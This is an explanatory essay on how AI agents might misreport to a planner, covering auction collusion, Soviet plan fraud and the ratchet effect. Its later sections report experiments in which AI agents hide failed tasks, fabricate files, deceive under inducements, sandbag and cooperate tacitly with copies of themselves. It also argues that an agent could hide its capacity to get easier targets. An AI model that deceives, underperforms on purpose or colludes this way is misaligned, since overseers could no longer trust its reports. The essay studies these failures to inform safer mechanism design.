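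Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* describes the same trick in an auction of radio licences worth billions of dollars, and traces it to bidders like A that want items only as a package. If A valued each unit separately at 9, B and C would each have to pay 9, and they would lose money by lying. Other kinds of collusion would still be possible. In the original running example, C could report that units are worth nothing to it, which would cut A's payment from 5 to 3, and A could do C a favour in return. The planner would receive less money, but the plan would stay the same.

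### One agent under two names

B takes a risk when it claims 18, because it loses 8 if C stays honest. A single agent that poses as both B and C does not face this risk. Suppose an agent D values one unit at 5 and two at 10. Under one name, it would have to pay 18 to win both units from A. If it registers twice and claims 18 under each name, it wins both and pays nothing.

An agent that would have won anyway can use false names to pay less. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example in which one bidder values each of two items at 7, and a rival values only the pair, at 12. The first bidder wins both items and pays 12. If it uses two different names to bid 7 for each item, it pays 5 for each, or 10 in total.

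Yokoo and colleagues proved that when agents may value packages of items, no auction can always find the best plan and also make honest bidding under a single name every agent's best choice. The planner may have to give up much of the plan's value to deter false names. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, no auction of m items in which agents gain nothing from false names can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the best possible value, or a fifth with nine items.

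False names can also backfire. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) shows that bidding too high under several names is not a safe strategy under VCG. Suppose D claims 18 under each of its two names, and an agent D did not know about wants one unit, which it values at 12. Each of D's names then pays 12, so D spends 24 on units worth 10. An attacker therefore needs to know something about its rivals.

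### Copies of one model

A planner may fill many local posts with copies of the same AI model. When copies make the same mistake, their reports seem to confirm each other, and a peer score rewards them all.

Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors. For human forecasters, it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If the errors are equally large, averaging three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the variance of the error by only about 15 per cent, compared with 53 per cent at a correlation of 0.2. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also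 had more errors in common, so this problem may grow as models improve.

Copies may also be able to coordinate without sending messages. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions where the aim is to pick the same answer as an unseen partner. The models often did as well as people or better, though they had trouble when the obvious choice depended on local culture. Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups. Giving models more time to reason did not help.

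Picking the same answer is easy to sustain, because no agent gains by choosing differently. In other cases, colluding agents may have to resist the temptation to betray one another. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) studied a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. They told nine models how similar they were to the other player. Six of the models always betrayed at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini betrayed at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent but not at all above that. Cooperation became much harder in a game with more than two players. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) found that telling models they were playing against themselves also changed how much they cooperated.

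The models that cooperated often reasoned that a similar player would make the same choice. Two copies that reasoned like this about the batches would compare the 7/9 they get if both always report H with the 2/3 they get if both are honest. They would ignore what either could gain by reporting L alone, and would choose the shared lie without having to agree on it. Kundu and colleagues did not test models against a planner, so we can still only guess whether copies would do this.

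Copies also make false identities easier to manage. A person posing as a hundred bidders has to run a hundred accounts, but an AI agent could assign each account to a copy of itself.

### Mixed models and verified identities

One natural response to collusion is for the planner to use different models and verify the agents' identities. Most of the evidence about using different models comes from simulated markets, where sellers can profit by keeping prices high together. These sellers don't report to a planner, but like colluding agents, they must find a joint strategy that benefits them at someone else's expense.

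Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had language models set prices for four firms that could not communicate. The four models were the cheapest versions from four companies, with little or no reasoning. Lee measured what share of a monopoly's extra profit the firms captured. They captured 79 per cent when all four used Claude, 72 per cent with Gemini and 24 per cent with DeepSeek. With GPT, they gained nothing because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers, not because they competed. The table shows some of the mixed markets.

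| Models in the market | Share of extra profit captured | Average for the same models in unmixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
| All four | 2% | 40% |

Mixing models therefore reduced collusion in some cases and increased it in others. Each figure is an average of only 20 runs, and none of the individual differences remains statistically significant after Lee corrects for the number of comparisons. Across all the mixed markets, collusion was not significantly lower than in the unmixed ones. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) also found that mixed groups of sellers were not always less prone to collude. Communication between sellers and pressure to make more profit increased collusion, while regulatory oversight reduced it.

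Differences in agents' goals and information seem to hinder collusion more than differences in their underlying models. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran markets with agents based on DeepSeek-R1. Two patient sellers raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10 per cent when one seller had only short-term goals, and to 7 per cent when one had less data about its competitor's past prices. Pairing a large model with a smaller one left prices 21 per cent above the competitive level, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. With three sellers the increase rose to 36 per cent, but it fell to 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five.

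A planner can use some of these findings more easily than a market can. It can keep each agent's reports secret from the others, so they cannot see whether a partner has kept its side of a bargain. It can also avoid telling agents that they are dealing with copies. But Kundu and colleagues found that models tended to judge another model very similar to themselves after reading its reasoning, so agents that work together may conclude that they are dealing with copies without being told.

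Verified identities deal well with false names. A planner that creates or licenses every agent knows how many there are, unlike an auctioneer on the internet. If D can register only once, it cannot pose as both B and C.

Verification does not stop a real B and a real C from lying together. If the planner knew that they were colluding, it could treat them as a single agent and charge them 18 for two units worth 10, which would make the lie unprofitable. It could also treat all copies of a model as one agent from the start. But copies that work for different teams may still compete for resources. If the planner had only one unit to give them, it would have to find out whether B or C needed it more, and each would again have a reason to exaggerate.

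## Misreporting when plans are made year after year

A planner that deals with the same agents every year learns about them from each plan, and the agents know it will use what it learns. An agent may therefore hide its abilities this year to get an easier plan next year. The Soviet Union is the largest real case of a planner that relied on its subordinates' reports. Its archives contain detailed evidence of the lies about resources and capacities that Shalizi mentioned in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*.

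### How Soviet enterprises misled their planners

Soviet planners set output targets, which ministries and local authorities passed down to factories and farms. A factory director who missed a monthly target by one percentage point usually lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2009) takes this figure from the economist Joseph Berliner, who interviewed emigrants who had worked in the Soviet economy.

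Directors also faced unreliable deliveries and targets that could rise without warning. According to Berliner, their first priority was to get a low target, so they had a reason to understate what their factories could produce. They also built up reserves of materials and equipment, which they kept secret because planners would have used any they knew about. Harrison warns that emigrants often knew of these practices only secondhand, but official records support much of what they described.

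*Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005) surveys research in Stalin-era archives. In one exchange, the minister of heavy industry asked how enterprises could receive half the supplies they requested and still meet their production plans in full. An official replied that, with 40 per cent of the supplies they requested, enterprises had fulfilled 102 per cent of one year's plan and 103 per cent of the previous year's. Enterprises also got materials through unofficial trades, so exaggerated requests may not explain the whole gap. But supply officials admitted that they could not check requests. One described giving 100 units to one branch of industry and 90 to another, then reversing the amounts the next quarter to see what happened.

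Enterprises that missed their targets could also lie about what they had produced. Harrison studied two sets of records of such fraud, one from a campaign of trials that followed a secret decree of 1946 and the other from investigations of party members.

| | Trials, 1946–47 | Party investigations, 1943–62 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases studied | 59 of 160 trials | 88 upheld out of 101 |
| Average number of people accused | 2.8 | 5.2 |
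| Average fraud, as a share of the plan | 25% | 22% |
| Average loss to the state | 124,000 roubles | 1.7 million roubles |

The shares of the plan are based on only 10 trials and 29 investigations. Officials probably picked out serious cases, so the averages don't describe typical frauds.

Most of these frauds required accomplices, because a buyer would notice if goods did not arrive. In 1960, officials in the Ukrainian district of Ovruch gave farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms were to store until spring. The state paid 680,000 roubles for them. By spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms bought them back on paper at the retail price, for 1.4 million roubles. The farms had met their delivery plan and the state buyers had met their trading plan. A planner that compared the two sets of accounts would have found that they agreed, but the farms had lost 720,000 roubles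 and the cities had received none of the potatoes.

### What the checks caught and missed

Only five of the 88 party cases involved hidden reserves, although Berliner's interviews suggest that such reserves were common. In all five, the reserves were discovered because an insider complained about other abuses, such as corruption or nepotism. An enterprise with reserves could deliver everything it had promised, so no buyer had a reason to complain. This makes understated capacity harder to detect than invented output.

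Success sometimes exposed larger conspiracies. In 1943, a tank factory reported that it had met its August target, though it finished the work in mid-September. Local party leaders helped it conceal the delay, and the factory did the same the next month. It then won third prize in a national competition. Harrison thinks the fraud probably came to light because the workers, who knew the prize was undeserved, began to grumble.

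Harrison also tried to infer which frauds the authorities missed. In the trials, 37 cases had one or two defendants and only six had three to five. Harrison suggests that medium-sized groups concealed fraud best because they had enough people to support one another's stories but few enough to keep a secret. That may be right, but there may also have been fewer groups of that size, and the gap is much smaller in the party investigations. Harrison's estimate that the authorities recorded about one minor fraud in a thousand is weaker still, because it uses a ratio of minor to major cheating taken from surveys of scientists.

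Rare checks can deter lying only if the penalties are large, and Soviet penalties were usually small. The campaign of 1946–47 was harsh, and courts convicted 242 of the first 249 people they tried. But four out of five party cases ended in a transfer to another post or something milder, and the penalties did not depend on the size of the fraud. Superiors had reason to be lenient, because experienced managers were scarce and the superiors often shared the credit for a plan that appeared to have succeeded.

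A lie could even do less damage than an honest attempt to carry out a bad plan. In the late 1950s, the party leader of Riazan province promised an enormous increase in meat deliveries. The province slaughtered much of its livestock and counted some of the meat more than once. Harrison argues that cheating less would have done more harm, because the province would have had to slaughter even more animals.

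Stalin responded to false reports by separating reporting from responsibility for results. According to Gregory and Harrison, he expected Gosplan, the state planning agency, to tell him the truth, and did not blame it when production fell short. Gosplan therefore had less reason to lie than a ministry did. But it could audit producers only occasionally, and most of its information still came from them.

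### A bonus for accurate targets

In 1971, Soviet planners began to introduce a bonus scheme that rewarded enterprises for volunteering high targets. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, published an analysis of it in 1976. The enterprise chooses a target T and then produces an amount y. Leaving out a fixed sum, its bonus is

βT + α(y − T) if y is at least T, and

βT − γ(T − y) if y is less than T.

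The enterprise earns β for each unit it promises and α for each unit it produces beyond its promise, and loses γ for each unit it falls short. The scheme works if α < β < γ. Suppose α is 0.2, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.8, and the enterprise can produce exactly 100 units.

| Target it volunteers | Bonus for the target | Adjustment for actual output | Final bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | +4 | 44 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
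| 120 | 60 | −16 | 44 |

The enterprise earns 0.2 instead of 0.5 for each unit it leaves out of its target. For each unit it promises but cannot produce, it earns 0.5 and then loses 0.8. Either way, it loses 0.3 per unit, or 6 for an error of 20 units. The enterprise therefore does best by reporting its capacity truthfully, even if the planner does not know that capacity.

An enterprise is rarely certain of its output. If it raises its target by one unit, it gains β − α when output turns out to be above the target, and loses γ − β when output turns out to be below. It should therefore keep raising the target until the chance of meeting it falls to

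(γ − β)/(γ − α).

With the rates above, this is 0.3/0.6, or one half, so the enterprise picks the median of its possible outputs. If output is equally likely to be anything from 80 to 120, it promises 100. A planner that wants promises that are more likely to be met can raise the penalty. At a penalty of 1.4, the enterprise promises 90, which it has a 75 per cent chance of meeting.

Weitzman recommended basing the rates on what output is worth to the planner. An unexpected extra unit may be worth little, while a missing part can stop production at several other factories, so the penalty for shortfalls should be especially high for parts and raw materials.

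The planner can interpret the target precisely only if the enterprise cares solely about its average bonus. An enterprise that dislikes risk promises less, and the planner may not know how much less. The analysis also takes the enterprise's inputs and mix of products as given. The enterprise still has a reason to exaggerate how much metal it needs if extra metal would let it produce and promise more.

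The scheme also doesn't protect anything the planner leaves out of its measure of output. Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, gives the example of a factory that must make 100 loaves and skimps on their quality. In Cheliabinsk in 1960, officials accepted 36 unfinished blocks of flats as complete, even though some had no roofs.

### The ratchet effect

Weitzman's calculation covers one period. Soviet planners usually set targets "from the achieved level", which meant adding to the previous year's result. A good year therefore led to a harder target. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because the target moves up easily but rarely comes down.

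Suppose the planner pays a bonus of 40 for meeting a basic target, and the enterprise gains 0.5 for each extra unit it volunteers and produces. The basic target is 80 in the first year and equals the previous year's output in the second. The enterprise can always produce 100, but each unit above 80 requires managerial effort equivalent to a loss of 0.1.

| Output | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Total |
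|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in both years | 50 − 2 = 48 | 40 − 2 = 38 | 86 |
| 80, then 100 | 40 | 50 − 2 = 48 | 88 |

An enterprise that hides capacity loses 8 in the first year and gains 10 in the second. If it hides capacity in the first nine of ten years, it gains 18 in total, and the planner loses 20 units of output in each of those nine years. The enterprise is obedient throughout, since it always produces what it promised.

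The Soviet reform was meant to fix targets and bonus rates for five years at a time. Weitzman thought this would reduce the problem without removing it, because an enterprise would wait longer to benefit from hiding its capacity. But in the last year before a reset, the temptation to hide capacity could be stronger than under annual planning, since one poor result might make the next five years easier.

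*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analysed an enterprise that weighs its present reward against harder targets later. Harrison's findings on Soviet managers who invented output fit this account. These managers could have claimed almost any figure, and the state paid generously for exceeding the plan, but they typically claimed little more than the plan required. In the 16 cases where the records give the claim, the lowest was 100 per cent of the plan and the median was 100.9 per cent.

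### Planners that cannot commit themselves

In the bonus example, the planner raises the target by a fixed rule. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) studies a planner that can choose whatever terms look best after it sees the first year's output. The next example uses a simple version of the paper's model.

A firm is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which. Producing y units costs an efficient firm y²/4 and an inefficient one y²/2. The planner pays 10 per unit and charges a fixed fee of 50. An inefficient firm does best by producing 10 units, when its revenue just covers its costs and the fee. An efficient firm does best by producing 20 units, which makes it a profit of 50. If it produces only 10 to look inefficient, its profit is 25.

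If the planner sees an output of 20, it knows that the firm is efficient and can set terms for the second year that leave the firm no gain. If every firm produces 10, the planner learns nothing and keeps the old terms. An honest efficient firm therefore gains 50 + 0 = 50 over two years, while one that hides its efficiency in the first year gains 25 + 50 = 75.

The planner could raise its first-year price so that a firm gives up more by producing too little. But the higher price may cost the planner more than the information is worth. Freixas and colleagues show that when the two kinds of firm are similar, the planner may do best to let the efficient firm hide its efficiency. In intermediate cases, an efficient firm hides it only some of the time.

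If the planner promised to keep the same terms, the firm could produce 20 units in both years and gain 100, so it would have no reason to hide its efficiency. But a planner that knows the firm is efficient can do better by breaking the promise. Laffont and Tirole (1988) point out that organisations often cannot bind themselves in advance, because contracts are costly to write and nobody can foresee every event. This leaves someone with discretion, which they can use to exploit what others have revealed.

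Stalin's government was an extreme case, in which officials labelled almost every plan "draft" or "preliminary" and any superior could change it. According to Gregory and Harrison, searches of the ministries' archives have found only one final annual plan, for light industry in 1939. Changeable plans let Stalin move resources when circumstances changed, but an enterprise that revealed spare capacity had no protection against new demands on that capacity.

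Researchers disagree about how strongly people respond to the ratchet. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* (Bain, Miller and colleagues) questions the usual view that the ratchet leads managers to produce less than they can. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) found that tests in earlier studies could detect an effect where none existed. The experimental evidence is clearer. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects without labour market competition and almost none with it.

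### Rescuing failing projects

The ratchet gives an agent a reason to understate its abilities, but an agent that wants a new project approved has a reason to understate the project's cost. Suppose a project is worth 10 to the planner and costs 14, in two instalments of 7. The agent claims that it costs only 8 in total, and the planner approves it and pays the first 7 before learning the true cost. Finishing the project then costs another 7 and yields 10, while cancelling it yields nothing, so the planner finishes it and loses 4 overall.

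The economist János Kornai said that an enterprise has a soft budget constraint when it can overspend because it expects the state to rescue it. Such an enterprise has less reason to economise or to estimate its costs honestly. The state may not want to support failing enterprises, but it cannot credibly threaten to abandon them.

Gregory and Harrison found evidence of this in Soviet military research, which the state funded in instalments. Once the state had spent money on a project, it often paid for more work than it would have approved if it had known everything at the start. Officials kept funding unsuccessful projects, including steam-powered bombers, for years. But enterprises had to lobby to be rescued, and the state could demote or punish managers even when it kept their establishments open.

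Attempts to make enterprises responsible for their own spending soon failed. At the end of 1932, the industry minister Sergo Ordzhonikidze cancelled the central plans for supplying equipment to several heavy industries and told buyers and producers to make their own arrangements. The buyers expected someone else to pay, so they had little reason to order carefully, and they placed vastly inflated orders. Within months the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had the keenest reformers dismissed.

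### Which causes apply to AI agents

Freixas and colleagues expected some form of ratchet effect in any long relationship where one side has hidden information and the other learns over time. They mentioned taxation and delegation within firms but not AI, so applying their argument to AI agents is an inference. The argument requires only that the agent cares about later plans and that the planner uses past results to make them. The agent does not have to care about a salary or career. If C wants its team to produce good results over several years, it may hide a faster method now so that the planner keeps sending it computing capacity.

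A planner could discourage hiding by replacing its agents often. In the bonus example, hiding capacity costs the manager 8 now and gains 10 next year, so a manager with more than a one-in-five chance of leaving before then does better to be honest. But this works only if the manager stops caring about the enterprise after leaving it. An AI agent whose aim is its team's success would still hide capacity, because its successor would benefit from the easier plan. Erasing the agent's memory would not help either, because it can work out how this year's output will affect next year's plan without remembering last year.

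Competition, which nearly eliminated the ratchet effect in experiments, might work better. If another agent could take over the work, an agent that pretended to be slow would risk losing it. But copies of one model may be poor competitors because they could all hide the same ability.

The planner could instead limit its use of what it learns. If it kept the basic target at 80 in the bonus example, the enterprise would produce 100 every year. Each year after the first, the planner would pay 10 more in bonus than if the enterprise were honest under the ratchet. An AI planner might make a promise to keep the target fixed more believable than Stalin could, for example by running a published program that its agents can inspect. But whoever controls the program may be able to change it, and a fixed target soon becomes far too easy if the agents' abilities improve quickly.

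It may also be hard to remove the soft budget constraint by making the planner more rational. In the example of the project that cost 14, the planner was right to pay the second instalment, given what it had already spent. A more intelligent planner would make the same choice unless it had committed itself to cancelling projects that exceeded their estimates, and that rule would sometimes force it to abandon work worth finishing.

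Soviet planners tended to forgive managers because they were hard to replace. A planner that uses AI agents is less likely to do this, because it can easily copy an agent and so can remove one that lies. But if the replacement is a copy with the same aims and incentives, the planner should expect the same reports.

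## How AI agents report in experiments

The compliance argument assumes that agents do as they are told, and mechanism design assumes that incentives influence what they report. Experiments on AI agents now offer evidence about both.

Researchers at the software company Salesforce developed an early example, the AI Economist, from 2020 to 2022. An AI planner set income taxes in a small simulated economy, where agents gathered materials, traded and built houses. Both the planner and the agents learned by trial and error. The agents learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which reduced their tax. The planner's taxes still did better than a standard formula from economics on a measure combining equality and productivity, perhaps because the planner learned to set them while the agents were learning to avoid them. Those agents learned only from the simulation, whereas language models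 are also trained on much of what people have written about auctions, contracts and lying, so they could behave differently.

### Rules that do and don't reward lying

A matching rule assigns agents to places, such as jobs or schools, without payments. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested five of these rules on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents each submitted a ranking of five places. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made it as easy as possible to find lies that would get them a better place. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of rule, model, setting and preferences, and counted a ranking as truthful only if it matched the agent's real one exactly.

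The Boston rule, which Boston's public schools once used, often rewards lying. Suppose sites P, Q and R each need one of three machines, X, Y and Z. P and Q prefer X to Y to Z, while R prefers Y to X to Z. If two sites want the same machine, P has priority over Q, and Q over R. The Boston rule starts by granting first choices, and these assignments are final. If everyone is honest, P gets X, R gets Y and Q is left with Z. If Q pretends that Y is its first choice, it gets Y because it has priority over R.

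Deferred acceptance keeps every assignment provisional until the end. Q honestly asks for X, loses to P, then asks for Y and gets it by displacing R. Neither Q nor any other site can gain by lying.

Two of the other rules, random serial dictatorship and top trading cycles, are also strategy-proof. Random serial dictatorship goes through the agents in random order and gives each its highest-ranked remaining place. Top trading cycles lets agents exchange their priorities at different places. The fifth rule, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, sets aside claims that block other agents without helping the claimant. This gives some agents better places but occasionally lets an agent gain by lying.

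| Rule | Can a lie help? | Truthful reports by language models | Truthful reports by people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Never | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Never | 95% | about 55% |
| Top trading cycles | Never | typically 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Sometimes | 87% | about 70% |
| Boston | Often | much lower than under the other rules | many people misreport |

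The comparisons with people are closest for the two versions of deferred acceptance, because Hoshino and colleagues reused the instructions and some of the preferences from an experiment on people. The models' figures for those two rules cover only the preferences used in both experiments.

Under the Boston rule, agents that misreported often got a place they preferred, so their lies look strategic. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, many misreports left the agent worse off, even where a better lie existed. Under top trading cycles, no lie can help, so Gemini's misreports there must have been mistakes. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether agents misunderstood the complicated rules or tried to manipulate them and failed.

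Some agents mentioned the names of mechanisms and their best strategies, although the prompts contained neither. They may have been recalling published research instead of working out the answer. A planner can benefit from this by using a well-known rule, but agents may be less honest under a new one. Truthful reporting was about 4 percentage points less common when the prompt described a job market instead of a choice of schools.

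The experiment also compared rules with free negotiation. A match is stable if no agent and place prefer each other to what they got. When the models negotiated in random pairs, they reached a stable match in at most 60 per cent of trials in any setting, compared with at least 86 per cent under deferred acceptance. Negotiation worked better when agents could choose whom to approach, and in a few settings it did as well as deferred acceptance.

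These results come from small markets and two models, and GPT-5.2 ran without extended reasoning. A model that reasoned longer might make fewer mistakes under top trading cycles but find more profitable lies under the rules that allow them.

The sealed-bid VCG auction in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* shows that a misreport can also be harmless. One bidder valued the item at 90 and the next-highest bidder valued it at 65, so the first should have won and paid 65. In 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout, the first bidder bid 90 every time. In 30 trials with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it bid 90 only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100, but it still won every time. Under VCG, the winner's own bid does not affect the price it pays.

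The smaller model's inaccurate bids therefore neither helped nor hurt it. They look more like carelessness than strategy, but careless bids can still lead a planner to give an item to the wrong agent, as a bid of 75 would have done if a rival had valued the item at 85. Measurement errors can also look like dishonesty. In the first run with Llama 4 Scout, the analysis software took the first number in each reply as the bid instead of the last, which made the model seem less truthful than it was. Both models are small and much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

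### Agents that compete to be selected

In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a clearer reason to lie. Six agents, running on two small Qwen3 models and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each contributed a result to a web search and then reported how likely that result was to be relevant. The system selected the two agents with the highest reports. The researchers recorded each agent's confidence before telling it what it could gain, and repeated this for 200 searches.

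When selection was the only reward, agents raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a score for accuracy reduced the exaggeration to 0.07, but about half the eligible agents still stated high enough confidence to pass the cut-off for selection.

An accuracy score alone cannot remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose an agent estimates that its result has a 60 per cent chance of being relevant, but must claim 70 per cent to be selected. Under the experiment's scoring rule, exaggerating by 0.1 lowers its score by an average of 0.1², or 0.01. If selection is worth 0.2 to the agent, it still gains 0.19 overall by lying.

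The planner can deduct 0.2, the value of selection to the agent, from the payment of any agent it selects. The agent then gains nothing from selection, and a lie only lowers its accuracy score. But if the planner guesses that selection is worth 0.15 and deducts that instead, the agent still gains 0.05 from selection and loses only 0.01 by lying. So the planner must know quite precisely what the agent wants, which is part of the agent's type.

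Zhou and colleagues tested this payment and a version that adds a VCG charge and a reward for results that prove relevant. The agents chose what to claim and could use a tool that calculated their expected payoff from each possible report but did not identify the best one.

| What agents were rewarded for | Payoff tool | Eligible agents whose claims crossed the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Selection only | No | 95.8% |
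| Selection and accuracy | No | 51.6% |
| Selection and accuracy | Yes | 75.3% |
| Accuracy, with the value of selection deducted | Yes | 2.1% |
| The same, with a VCG charge and a reward for relevant results | Yes | 0.8% |

The agents were much more honest when the payment rewarded honesty, which is good evidence that incentives affect what language models report. The figures also suggest that better calculation makes a flawed mechanism worse, since more agents crossed the cut-off with the tool than without it when the payment still rewarded lying. A planner should therefore not expect more capable agents to be more honest under rules they can exploit.

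The VCG charge made little difference when agents could calculate their payoffs exactly, but it helped when their calculations were slightly wrong. In a simulation with small random errors, the share of reports that changed who was selected fell from 18.6 per cent without the charge to 11.2 per cent with it. The charge also helped when the planner misjudged the value of selection by 5 per cent. With the charge, the system selected the same agents as honest reports would have in 46.5 per cent of cases, compared with about 15 per cent without it.

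The planner does not have to check every result. If it checks one in ten and multiplies the rewards that depend on those checks by ten, the average incentive stays the same. But payments vary about 15 times as much as when it checks every result, and in more than half the rounds it checks none. Agents that dislike risk might not respond as the theory assumes.

Zhou and colleagues told the agents exactly what they could gain and treated their first stated confidence as their true belief. Even when incentives were neutral, an agent's second answer differed from its first by 0.185 on average, so part of every measured difference is noise. The guarantee also fails if agents collude or want something the planner does not control.

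### What agents hide from a supervisor

Normal work assignments do not specify a payoff for every report, but Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that economists' tools still apply. In many AI systems, a supervising agent divides a task among other agents and combines their answers. Each of these agents has read material that the supervisor has not, may reveal only some of its reasoning, and has internal calculations that the supervisor cannot easily interpret. The supervisor could read everything itself, but that would defeat much of the purpose of delegating.

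Rauba and colleagues define agency loss as the gap between the result a supervisor wants and the result it gets. In the running example, the loss is 3 when C claims that its first unit is worth 20. They recommend better monitoring to counter hidden actions and better screening to counter hidden types. Their argument depends on agents having goals that conflict with the supervisor's. For evidence of such conflict, they rely on simulations in which models acted against their operators, for instance after learning they might be replaced.

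Agents also give false reports when nobody has set up a conflict. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not complete properly, for example because the tool for reading a file was broken. The instructions offered no reward for lying. When agents could not open a file, the share of cases in which they failed to say so ranged from 27.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 per cent for Kimi K2. Some agents wrote a file themselves and passed it off as one they had downloaded. Telling agents not to do such things helped only a little.

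Guo and colleagues count any report that makes a failed task look successful as deception, whatever its cause. Some of these reports may not serve any aim of the agent's own. An agent might fill a gap out of habit, and strict output formats made the problem worse, perhaps because they leave little room to admit failure. But a planner that receives an invented stock figure is misinformed whatever the agent's motive. A separate limitation is that the models are more than a year old.

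Later tests examined what makes false reports more common. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both versions of a task gave the same facts, but one added an inducement to deceive: a threat, a possible reward, weak checking, or a demand that conflicted with accurate reporting. Claude Fable 5 judged the results, and its judgements matched those of human reviewers in 97 per cent of a sample of 100. The table shows how often four of the models deceived with and without an inducement.

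| Model | Reporting the results of tools | Coding | Long tasks with many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% → 37% | 2% → 32% | 2% → 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% → 36% | 20% → 64% | 58% → 83% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6% → 55% | 5% → 40% | 3% → 100% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24% → 81% | 4% → 22% | 22% → 99% |

Deception increased for every model and every type of task, by an average of about 42 percentage points. On tasks where models reported tool results, a possible reward was the strongest inducement for eight of the nine models, and threats were the weakest for seven. The rewards were for appearing to succeed, not for telling the truth. The results therefore agree with the experiments on selection that incentives affect agents' behavior and that rewarding good news works against the planner.

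Deception was least common in software engineering, where tests can expose a false claim. Xu and colleagues suggest that ease of checking may explain this. That explanation fits the case for verification, but the types of task also differ in other ways.

Some inducements also make it hard to tell deception from obedience. In one example, the agent had to assess a claim while a department demanded that it keep the original conclusion. An agent that hid contrary evidence was arguably following instructions. A planner that never makes such demands may see less deception than the table shows.

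Agents did not always comply either. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of inducements in the same tasks from one to four, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7 to 19.3 per cent. Its refusal rate rose from 24.2 to 57.0 per cent, apparently because the request looked suspicious. Such refusals are desirable, but they contradict the assumption that AI agents simply do as they are told. A planner's legitimate order might also fail if it looks like manipulation.

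Penalties influence some models more than others, and may have no effect on some. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes games in which agents held different ranks and the visibility of punishment varied. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never deceived when punishment was fully visible, and deceived in 2.0 to 4.3 per cent of cases when it was anonymous. Qwen deceived in about 21 per cent of cases under both conditions.

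An agent can also mislead a supervisor by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that leading models could underperform selectively on request, and that some did so without being asked. The paper borrows a test that psychologists use to check whether patients are exaggerating memory problems. On questions with four options, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 per cent right by guessing. Someone who gets only 5 per cent right probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

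This test did not work well on the small language models in the study. When told to underperform, they tended to favour particular positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the correct answers, so their scores did not show that they knew more. Larger models may behave differently, but a planner can't assume its agents are trying their best just because their scores aren't suspiciously bad.

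### Groups of agents

A planner needs more than truthful answers from its agents, because someone must also notice how the parts of a plan affect one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In its 77 scenarios, users had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. The table shows how much of the best possible result the two Claude models achieved in three of the four settings. The agents in each team could exchange messages.

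| What users shared | Opus 5: one coordinator | Opus 5: one agent per user | Sonnet 5: one coordinator | Sonnet 5: one agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments, with facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In the fourth setting, where groups arranged meals or trips, the coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often as a team did.

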